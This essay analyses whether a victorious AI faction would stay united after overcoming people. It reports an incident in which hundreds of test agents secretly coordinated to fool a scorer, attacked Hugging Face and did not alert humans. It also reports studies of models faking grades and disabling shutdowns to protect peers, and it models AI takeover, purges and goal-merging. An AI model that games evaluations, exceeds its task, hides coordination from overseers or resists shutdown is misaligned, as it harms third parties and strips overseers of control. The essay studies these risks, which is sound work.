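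In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

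Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of a group of AI agents. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Their evidence for what the agents believed and wanted is mostly the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting.

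Most of the agents went to the message board because of impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. In the first message, an agent asked for ideas about an impossible task.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag calculated this way. They set out together to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. In fact it did not read their records, and they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. Hundreds of agents shared an aim because of a danger that did not exist, much as the Romans may have gone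 on fearing Carthage after it had become harmless.

Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records in private data | 89 |
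| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, nearly every agent had a reason to join that concerned its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others.

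About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them seem to have stayed out on principle. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined, so no more than about 50 of the agents that stayed out were on the board at the time.

### What the agents gave up for each other

Cohesion requires members to make sacrifices for one another, but most of the help on the board required little sacrifice. An agent that posted a useful method could keep using it, and nothing in either report suggests that one agent's success lowered another's score. The agents had no spoils to divide, so in this respect they resembled NATO's members more than the Afghan mujahideen.

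Some agents did take risks. Finding out how the scorer worked, or whether an agent could get its task replaced with an easier one, meant trying things that might permanently ruin the agent's own task. An agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and some recruiters pressed hard. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against the experiment but that fairness required it, and it appears to have gone ahead.

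These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Recruiters sought out agents with little working time left, and many volunteers thought they were bound to fail because their records already contained an undeserved flag. Suppose an agent puts its own chance of passing at 1 per cent and expects its experiment to raise the chances of 100 other agents by 1 percentage point each. On average, it gives up a hundredth of a pass to gain one pass for the others, so it would volunteer if it valued another agent's success at more than a hundredth of its own. An agent with an even chance of passing would have to value the others' success at more than half its own.

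At least one agent reasoned this way and decided against the risk. It had proposed that agents leave behind a script to report on the scorer after they finished, and several others tried this. When its own turn came, it judged the likely gain too small to justify the danger to its task and deleted the script minutes before submitting its work. Another agent, which still had a very large budget of working time, hesitated to end its run for an experiment. It agreed when others urged it to, after writing that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

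Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. New arrivals often took on a share of the work without much thought about whether it would help them. Training is a likely reason, since about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI says its agents are supposed to stay isolated in most settings, but in some it lets them delegate work and talk to each other. During training, some agents also learned to leave notes for each other in places that OpenAI had not provided for this, and the training process then reinforced the behaviour.

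A trained habit can still produce real sacrifices, and Ibn Khaldun thought human loyalty also came largely from upbringing. But the habit may not be an attachment to particular companions. An agent with this habit might help any agent it met, and a developer could train the habit away.

The instructions explain why the agents had similar aims but not why they helped each other. They limited each agent to the intended flaw and did not mention helping others, as one agent noted when it considered whether to share a discovery. Imitation of human writing probably also contributed. The agents wrote of owners, deadlines, vetoes and sacrifice, which they could have picked up from texts about human organisations. We cannot tell from their reasoning how much this influenced what they did.

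A common problem seems to have mattered more than a common origin. Most of the agents were copies of one model, but those that formed teams with their "exact duplicates" used the phrase for agents with the same task. Agents running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the same board and joined the attack.

### Quarrels, vetoes and refusals

The agents often got in each other's way, so they developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding while its team needed a missing file that only the owner was allowed to replace. Another agent hesitated to break this rule, but it announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

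Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that its work had been overwritten after it asked others to hold off, and wrote that whoever did it must be reckless or malign. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Some agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

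These rules resemble the procedures for dealing with mistrust that Wallander thought kept NATO together. They held up reasonably well, but the agents mostly wanted the same thing and had little to gain by cheating one another. Neither report describes any penalty for an agent that broke the rules.

Outright refusal was rare. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept attacking but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as unwanted contact or manipulation. Many others wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued it. One of them said it did so because its task was impossible and its peers were also attacking.

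Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. The agents' stated reasons were that reporting was not their task or that they saw no easy way to do it, although the lack of reports could look like solidarity against outsiders.

The investigators could not read millions of words of reasoning themselves, so they relied heavily on other agents to analyze it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators warn that the agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the accounts of individual agents.

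### How long the group kept to a common task

The group's main message board began late on 8 July. At first agents mostly used it to look for proper solutions to their tasks, but by 10 July most messages were about fooling the scorer. On the morning of 11 July one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others dropped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon about 60 per cent of messages and files concerned the attack.

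The agents were more committed to passing the test than to any one project. The main coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task, and it appeared to lose interest when they found none. When the attack wound down, some of the remaining agents returned to an earlier project.

We do not know how long the group would have held together. At about 01:30 on 12 July, just over three days after the first message, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. The agents had not found a way past the imagined scorer by then, so they never had to decide what to do after succeeding.

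The group survived some turnover. When the agent that started the board was running low on working time, it sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task, which became the main coordinator. Another group of agents found the board after 13 July and also began signing messages. An earlier board had disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server that held it, and different agents had built a new one within two days. Written notes passed on what the group knew. They could also have passed on a sense of belonging, but later agents had the same kind of problem as earlier ones and would have had reason to use the board anyway.

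### Games between teams of models

Experiments with games are much smaller, but the researchers choose who plays whom, which makes causes easier to separate. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether a rival team makes language models cooperate more. They used three small open models, far weaker than the ones in the Hugging Face attack, and ran every tournament five times per model, with all six players running on the same model.

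The players met in pairs and played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each player chose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperated, they got 3 points each, and if neither did, they got 1 each. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5. The instructions called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the wording would not bias the models.

In the first version, there were no teams and everyone played everyone. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. In the third, there were again two teams, but players played teammates as well as rivals. The figures are the share of choices that were cooperative.

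| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when they had both teammates and rivals, and mainly with their teammates. Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups encourages cooperation within them, as it does among people. Cogito did not fit the pattern, and it answered questions about the game less accurately than the other two.

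The instructions may explain the result just as well. Tonini and Galke told players without teams to aim for the highest personal score, and players who met both teammates and rivals to aim for the highest group and personal score. Two teammates who both cooperate earn their team 6 points, against 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so a player following this instruction has a reason to cooperate with teammates. Six of the 15 matches in the third version were between teammates. If players had always cooperated in those matches and never in the others, and all the matches had been equally long, the cooperation rate would have been 40 per cent, compared with Phi4's actual rate of 43 per cent.

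The first moves are a little harder to explain in this way, because players did not yet know whether they faced a teammate or a rival. Phi4 cooperated on 43 per cent of first moves when it had both, and on 29 per cent in each of the other versions. Qwen3's rate rose similarly, from 26 or 27 per cent to 39 per cent. These estimates are rough because there were only five tournaments of each kind, and the instructions still differed between versions.

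An experiment to isolate the effect of a rival would give every team the same goal and vary only whether another team existed. Tonini and Galke also kept the rival in place until the end of each tournament, so they did not test whether cooperation falls when an enemy disappears. Language models would suit such a test because researchers can run the same team repeatedly, removing the rival in some runs and keeping it in others.

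Models do not always cooperate with their own group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free riders in public-goods games. The Hugging Face agents also reasoned at length but seldom behaved like this. Their training may explain the difference, but so may the stakes. Contributing in the games costs a player money, whereas an agent usually lost nothing by sharing a method on the message board. According to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), behaviour in games predicts how well teams of models perform at scientific work. Such behaviour would be a poor guide to the Hugging Face agents unless the games also matched what each agent stood to lose.

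Two other experimental designs more closely resemble the quarrels inside a winning coalition. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a repeated public-goods game with three players, the fewest that allow two to side against the third. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers, elections and punishment, so models compete for power within their own group. Experiments like these could show whether a model that gains control shuts out the models that helped it, as rulers do in Ibn Khaldun's account.

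### Models that favour or protect other models

People tend to favour members of their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups on a trivial basis. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026) cites two studies from the same year that report a similar bias in language models, and it examines stakes, observed norms and reputation as possible explanations. Models may also have learned the bias from human writing, which is full of people taking sides. If a trivial label is enough to create the bias, a different label might redirect it, which would make the bias a weak basis for lasting loyalty.

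Models may also disobey instructions to protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on tasks in which another model faced shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade another model's work, and a low grade would lead to that model's removal. All eight models sometimes protected the other model by giving false grades, disabling the shutdown or copying it to a safe place. The rate varied greatly and reached 99 per cent in some conditions. Models protected even those that had been uncooperative in the past, but they protected cooperative ones more.

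Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer, and that the models learned about the relationship from documents they came across while working. That rules out a direct instruction as the cause. But the documents described a familiar human situation, in which a colleague with a known record is about to be removed, and a model could be continuing the story as a person might. In a second article, Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers considered this explanation and two others, a general reluctance to harm other agents and something like "AI solidarity".

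Researchers who repeated the experiments tested four models for solidarity by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. They found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI. A small preference for AI peers could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that these models were not siding with AI systems against people. Past cooperation influenced them more reliably, and two copies of a model would lack that history if they had never worked together.

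## Would an AI faction come apart once nobody opposed it?

Suppose that an AI faction has overcome all human resistance and that no AI outside it is strong enough to challenge it. The case for a split has five premises:

1. The members cooperated because they faced a common opponent.
2. Victory removes that opponent.
3. The members want different things.
4. Each member can act alone.
5. Nobody can enforce a settlement between them.

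If all five are true, we should expect the members to stop helping each other, but not necessarily to go to war. War also requires at least one member to think it would gain more by attacking than it would lose by fighting.

The first two premises come from the Roman argument and the other three from the study of winning coalitions. Ibn Khaldun's causes of decay are not on the list, because they work whether or not anybody opposes the rulers.

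Which premises hold depends on what kind of members the faction has. They could be copies of one model that all aim for the same outcome, no matter who brings it about. They could be copies whose goals are about themselves. For example, two identical programs that each aim to keep themselves running are rivals if there is only enough electricity for one. They could be different models that allied because none could win alone. Or they could be many systems under one controller, an AI that assigns the work and can shut down or retrain the rest.

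| Premise | Copies, shared goal | Copies, self-regarding goals | Different models | One controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They cooperated because of the opponent | Only in part | Largely | Largely | No, they obeyed |
| Victory removes the opponent | If they believe it | If they believe it | If they believe it | If the controller believes it |
| They want different things | No, unless they drift apart | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
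| Each can act alone | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| Nobody can enforce a settlement | They hardly need one | Uncertain | Uncertain | False |

### Why a member would stop helping

Suppose that each member would lose 100 units of value if people defeated the faction. By helping, a member gives up 5 units but cuts the risk of defeat by 8 percentage points, which saves it 8 units on average. Even a member that cares only about itself therefore expects to gain 3 units overall by helping. After the victory there is no risk left to cut, so the same help would leave it 5 units worse off.

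A penalty could keep the member working. If members that don't help lose 6, helping is again the better choice, by 1.

A shared goal could also hold the faction together, as long as there is still useful work to do. Suppose the faction has ten members and needs to maintain its power stations. One member's work adds 20 to what the whole faction can achieve, or 2 for each member. A member with a self-regarding goal counts only its own 2, while a member with the shared goal counts all 20 because it doesn't mind which member uses the electricity.

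| Situation | Gain from helping | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy present | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Enemy gone | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Enemy gone, penalty of 6 for not helping | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Enemy gone, power stations to maintain, self-regarding goal | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Enemy gone, power stations to maintain, shared goal | 20 | 5 | +15 |

Imposing the penalty takes effort, and a self-interested member would rather leave that to the others. A controller that can switch members off doesn't have this problem.

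A shared goal can lead members of a group to make great sacrifices without any attachment to each other. An AI copy that cares only about the outcome would accept its own deletion if that helped, and would delete another copy just as readily. Ibn Khaldun's tribesmen, who would die for their kin, would not have killed a relative to make the camp more efficient.

The example also suggests that slackness may be self-limiting. Helping is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk of defeat by more than 5 percentage points. If the members stop guarding against a revolt, the risk of one may rise until guarding is worthwhile again. They would have to notice the danger in time, though, and they would be more likely to do so if it grew slowly than if it arrived all at once.

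### Is the enemy really gone?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face suggest that the first premise is too simple. They faced a common obstacle, but most of them also ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate. A habit learned in training does not depend on having an enemy, so it could persist after a victory until later training removed it.

The second premise depends on what the members believe. Even a faction that has won may still suspect that humans are secretly building a rival AI. But AI systems could probably test whether such fears are true better than the Roman Senate could, since they might be able to monitor every large computer on Earth.

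Expansion could also create new opponents. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy from inside or outside. By his definition, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of it. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a faction that sent copies there would wait over eight years for the answer to any order, and by then the colony might have become an outside power.

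### Copies and strangers

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives the best-known reason to expect copies to stay united. The paper discusses emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Different experiences might make the copies diverge, but they could agree to let the group delete them after a limited time and replace them with fresh copies of the original.

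The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that winning systems in nature and business achieve much more loyalty on a small scale than on a large one. Values are better integrated within one brain than within a family, for example. This is a fair summary of the past, but no family or firm has consisted of exact copies. The trillions of cells in an animal's body come closer, since they have nearly the same genes, and most of them die without reproducing. The exception is cancer, which begins when a cell's genes change. This comparison suggests that size matters less than how accurately the group copies its members and how quickly it finds the faulty ones.

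Shulman's argument, like the theory behind Turchin's frontier model, relies on competition between groups, which would end once a superorganism had absorbed all its rivals. The superorganism could still choose to keep its members loyal by resetting them, but nothing outside it would punish it for stopping.

Copies of an AI with identical code may not share a goal, because a self-regarding goal refers to a different program in each copy. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will have self-regarding goals, shared goals, or neither. In tests, AI models have protected other models, which seemed to depend partly on past cooperation, but this doesn't show which kind of goal future systems will have.

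*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) claims that AI systems can never fully share each other's aims, because the proof that nobody can fully align an AI with people also applies between AIs. It concludes that people could side with some systems against others. Even if the proof is sound, a faction doesn't need full agreement. Human allies rarely agree about everything, and the members of NATO stayed together through bitter disputes. The third premise matters only if the AI faction's members disagree about something worth fighting over.

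### When attacking pays

Like an oarsman on a warship, an AI that depends on shared chips and electricity can stop working but can't leave. A system under one controller has even less freedom. The fourth premise is more plausible for an alliance of different models, each of which might have its own data centres, factories and weapons. These members could fight each other, and whether they would depends on how much they would lose by it.

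Suppose two members hold 50 each and a war would destroy a quarter of the total, leaving 75 for the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, each would end up with 37.5 on average, so both do better to keep their 50. A member should attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above two-thirds.

Surprise could raise the chance that far. Suppose whoever strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time. The attacker then expects 52.5 and its victim 22.5. If both strike at once, each expects 37.5. Each member does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and both end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

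For reasons like this, some writers on AI risk doubt that AIs with incompatible goals could cooperate for long, even against people. An AI that wants every available resource for its own project has to see any other AI as an obstacle, and two such AIs would each know that the other had reasoned the same way.

This is a serious argument, but it assumes that striking first gives a large advantage. If defence is easy, the members can live side by side without trusting each other. In the example, peace holds if surprise raises the chance of winning only to 60 per cent, because an attacker could then expect just 45. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could stop competition from driving events. The other two are a world government and strong coordination between many parties.

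Incompatible goals also leave room for compromise. An AI that wants as much of something as possible, and values each extra unit equally, would be as happy with half the world's resources as with an even chance of getting all of them. It would therefore prefer an equal split to a war it had an even chance of winning, if the war destroyed anything. Compromise is impossible only if a goal is all-or-nothing, for example if the AI wants to be the only one.

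### Bargains, mergers and enforcers

The fifth premise, that nobody can enforce a settlement, is the one that writers on AI dispute most. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is about people and AI systems, but the theory it uses applies to any two parties. In the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have if they stopped cooperating. What each would have without cooperation depends partly on what the other can do to it.

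Suppose A and B are dividing resources worth 100. If talks failed, they would fight, and on average A would end up with 40 and B with 20. An agreement saves the 40 that fighting would destroy. Nash's solution divides that 40 equally, so A gets 60 in total and B gets 40.

Suppose A grows stronger until a fight would leave it with 80 and B with nothing. If they bargained again, A would get 90 and B 10. B can foresee this, and if it expects to spend most of its future under the second bargain, it would do better to fight at once and expect 20. The first agreement is safe only if it stops A from growing stronger or guarantees B its share whatever happens later. AI systems might find these conditions harder to meet than states do, because a single upgrade could change their relative strength.

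*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a more general version of this point. When several capable systems respond to each other, each move changes the situation for the rest, so we have to ask which arrangements last as everyone adapts. An arrangement that suited every member at the time of victory might no longer suit any of them a year later.

The faction's members could avoid future bargaining by merging into one agent. A 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, predicts that AIs will coordinate far more easily than people do. Its main example is a merger in which two AIs combine their utility functions (the formulas that rank outcomes from worst to best) and become a single agent with a compromise goal.

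What each AI gains from a compromise depends on how the merged agent combines their goals. Suppose that two AIs value each unit of resources equally for their own projects. If the merged agent adds their goals with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it will spend everything on the first AI's project, because each unit scores more there. If it multiplies the goals instead, it will split the resources evenly. The second AI should refuse a merger that adds the goals unless it has a fair chance of getting the larger weight.

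A merger also requires each side to know the other's goals. Whatever goals present language models have are spread through billions of numbers, with no separate formula that another system could read, and a model might behave during an inspection as if it had different goals. More capable systems may be better at both inspection and deception. Merging would therefore depend on research into verifying AIs' goals, which hasn't succeeded yet and would also help people verify those goals.

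The members might instead build a new system together, give it control of the weapons and instruct it to enforce their agreement. This would turn an alliance of different models into a faction under one controller. The danger would come during the handover, when a member that had given up its weapons would be vulnerable to those that had not. The members could reduce this danger by disarming in small steps that the others can check.

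Bostrom describes an arrangement that needs no central enforcer. Agents adopt a moral code that requires them to treat fellow adopters better than outsiders. If enough agents follow it and can monitor each other well enough, even an agent that dislikes the code gains by adopting it. In the earlier example, this works if losing the others' cooperation would leave a member worse off by more than 5.

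These proposals mean we can't simply assume the fifth premise, though they don't show that a faction would reach a settlement. AIs might have several ways to bind themselves to an agreement, while the Afghan parties had none in 1992. The more easily AIs could verify each other's intentions, the less we could infer about them from the history of human coalitions.

### Forgetting, luxury and the ruler

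Ibn Khaldun's third generation loses its group feeling because it never shared the founders' life. AI systems can keep exact records, and can even store the founders themselves and run them again. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues on this basis that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can) could preserve detailed goals without loss and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. For example, it could restart a stored copy of an original system to judge whether a later decision still served the original aims.

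Their claim is about what is possible if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Allies that had just won a war and distrusted each other might never agree on which goals to preserve.

Records are also a weaker safeguard if the faction builds new models. A successor could read everything the founders wrote without sharing their aims, just as the grandson in Ibn Khaldun's account knows the family's traditions but lacks the founder's qualities. The founders would then have to train a powerful system to share a given aim, which their human developers failed to do. They could avoid this problem by training no successors. People with rivals can seldom safely stop improving their technology, but a faction without rivals could, so victory might remove the main reason to replace one generation with the next.

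Luxury has no close counterpart for an AI faction. Comfortable surroundings don't change a stored model, and its file will be the same after a thousand years if the faction copies it correctly. A faction whose models keep learning might become bad at fighting after a long peace, because neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new tasks, but this would make it weaker, not less cohesive. Ibn Khaldun's argument about rising costs applies better to AIs. If every member wants more computing power each year and the supply stops growing, whoever allocates it will have to disappoint some of them.

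The ruler who pushes out his companions has the closest counterpart in an AI faction. A large faction needs a member to assign hardware and decide which systems to retrain, and that member could use this power against the others. Ibn Khaldun's ruler relied on new clients who were never very attached to him. An AI ruler might do better, because it could alter the members it distrusted or replace them with copies of itself. But if its goal was self-regarding, each copy would have reason to want the top position, and the ruler would have created rivals as able as itself.

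The other members might anticipate this and act first. If they could inspect each other's actions, they could stop an early power grab more easily than the allies of Svolik's dictators can. But retraining could be much faster than a purge of ministers, so they might have only one chance to notice a power grab.

### Would having no rivals make the faction steadier?

The economist Bryan Caplan came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Sallust. In highlights from a book chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), he asked why the main totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime therefore has to control who comes next. But as long as it has freer rivals, it must expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology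 that solved the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that follows Caplan's argument, notes that free societies can bring down a totalitarian neighbour by their example as well as by force. A world regime would face neither danger. In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

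Caplan and Sallust could both be right, because Caplan asked how long a form of rule would last and Sallust asked whether the rulers would turn on each other. Stalin killed most of his old colleagues without endangering the regime. An AI faction could purge its own members in the same way and still rule the world, and by Caplan's standard it would be stable.

His argument also gives one reason to expect cohesion. Foreign rivals may divide a ruling group by offering its members help, refuge or another way of life. The Italian cities that deserted Rome could turn to Hannibal, but a discontented member of a victorious AI faction would have no rival to join. The same lack of rivals would also leave it nowhere to flee. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, remarks that a single world order would have no competing regimes to act as safety valves. The Abbasids' threatened relatives could flee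 to Spain or the Maghrib, whereas an AI that could not leave would have to submit or fight.

Bostrom thinks that a singleton might be perpetually stable if it had surveillance, mind control and other technologies good enough to prevent challenges from within. This risks being circular, because he defines a singleton partly by its ability to prevent internal threats. The definition leaves open whether a victorious faction would become a singleton. He allows that a singleton could contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, so its members would not need to agree about much.

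The 2026 talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* contrasts AI monotheism, in which one AI becomes far more capable than all the others and takes all the power, with AI polytheism, in which there are many AIs. A faction of different models would begin in polytheism, and whether it would stay cohesive is partly a question of whether it would end up in monotheism.

Hanson doubted that superorganisms could stay loyal on a large scale, and he also doubts that a world government would stay competent. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that organisms, firms, empires and large software systems tend to decay, while industries and ecosystems keep improving because new competitors replace old ones. A world government might be more like a single firm. Elsewhere on the blog, he grants that it could preserve itself more easily without outside threats,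 but thinks it would probably promise more than it could deliver.

The comparison with software is the most relevant to AI. Programmers add features and repairs to a large system until nobody dares to change it, and a faction that ran the world's factories would depend on many such systems. This decay would affect the faction's abilities before it affected its members' loyalty. It might still lead to quarrels if failures left members with less to share, or if they blamed each other for the failures.

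### What a split would mean for people

A faction without an enemy could change in at least four ways. Its members could do less for the common defence, agree to divide the world among themselves, purge some of their own, or go to war with each other. Some of these outcomes would be worse than others for the people still alive.

Slackness among the faction's members would probably be best for the people it rules. If members stopped guarding prisoners, checking computers or maintaining weapons, those people might recover some freedom without anyone granting it, but they would need to be numerous and organised enough to use the opportunity. The faction might also leave automatic defences running, which would work without anyone's loyalty.

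In a bargained division, a member that cared even a little about people might set aside part of its share for them, as long as the others didn't object. The outcome for people would also depend on how the members kept the peace. Hanson has argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines used one legal system both among themselves and with people, because the machines would endanger themselves by breaking it. The 2019 post on coordination replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep peace with each other. A complete settlement between them could therefore be worse for people than a tense one that relied on courts and property.

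A purge might change very little. It could remove the members most hostile to people or those friendliest to them, and people would have no say in which. It would also leave fewer independent decision-makers, making another split less likely.

After a total defeat, people would have no forces left to take advantage of open conflict among their conquerors, though they might hope for it. Either side would want human help only with something that people could still do and machines could not. The fighting could also destroy the power and water supplies that people needed to survive.

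Hanson eventually worried more about a world government that stayed competent than about one that rotted. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes a capable world government with bad values as the most worrying case he had missed. Similarly, an AI faction's cohesion would matter most to people if the faction were also good at getting what it wanted.

### Mistrust before the victory

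AI systems in an alliance that expect to fall out later have a reason to hesitate now, like the ally in the earlier example that is afraid of winning. The alliance could therefore be weakest while people still have something to offer its members.

One proposal is to set AIs against each other by rewarding each one for reporting the others, on the grounds that AIs whose aims differ from ours probably differ from each other too. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this proposal but argues that the AIs would ally against people anyway. This argument is worth taking seriously because AIs that agree on nothing else may all want to stop people from shutting them down or changing their goals, which would give them a common opponent of the kind the first premise describes.

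But each member also has to gain more from an alliance than from the alternative. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that people promise to reward any AI that cooperates with them when it could have helped a takeover. They would pay once AI was far more advanced, when payment would be cheap and they could easily check which systems had really cooperated.

Suppose an AI thinks a takeover has an even chance of success, and that its share afterwards would be worth 20 on average, allowing for the risk that its allies exclude it. Joining is then worth 10. If people offer it 15 to inform on the plot, and it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance they will keep their word, informing is worth 12, so it should inform. If its allies could guarantee it a share of 30, joining would be worth 15 and it would stay with them.

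On these figures, anything that helps the faction's members trust each other's promises makes the faction more dangerous. The mergers and enforcement systems that could hold it together after a victory would also make the victory more likely, if the members could agree on them in advance. People's credibility matters just as much, because if the AI thought there was only an even chance that people would honor their offer, the offer would be worth 7.5 and the AI would join the takeover.

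People may also be able to make an AI a poor ally for other AIs. The 2019 post on coordination points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or modify it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because people could undo the merger. Other systems would have similar reason to distrust its secret promises. The post presents the inability to merge as a drawback, since such an AI may lose out in competition with AIs that can. Before a takeover, though, this unreliability would help people, because conspiring AIs could not count on the systems people still controlled.

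This protection would fail against systems that cooperate out of habit, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have done. Nobody had offered those agents a reward for alerting a human, so we can't tell from the incident whether one would have worked. But the reasons some of them gave for not alerting anyone suggest that it would help to give agents a simple way to report other agents and tell them that reporting is part of their job.
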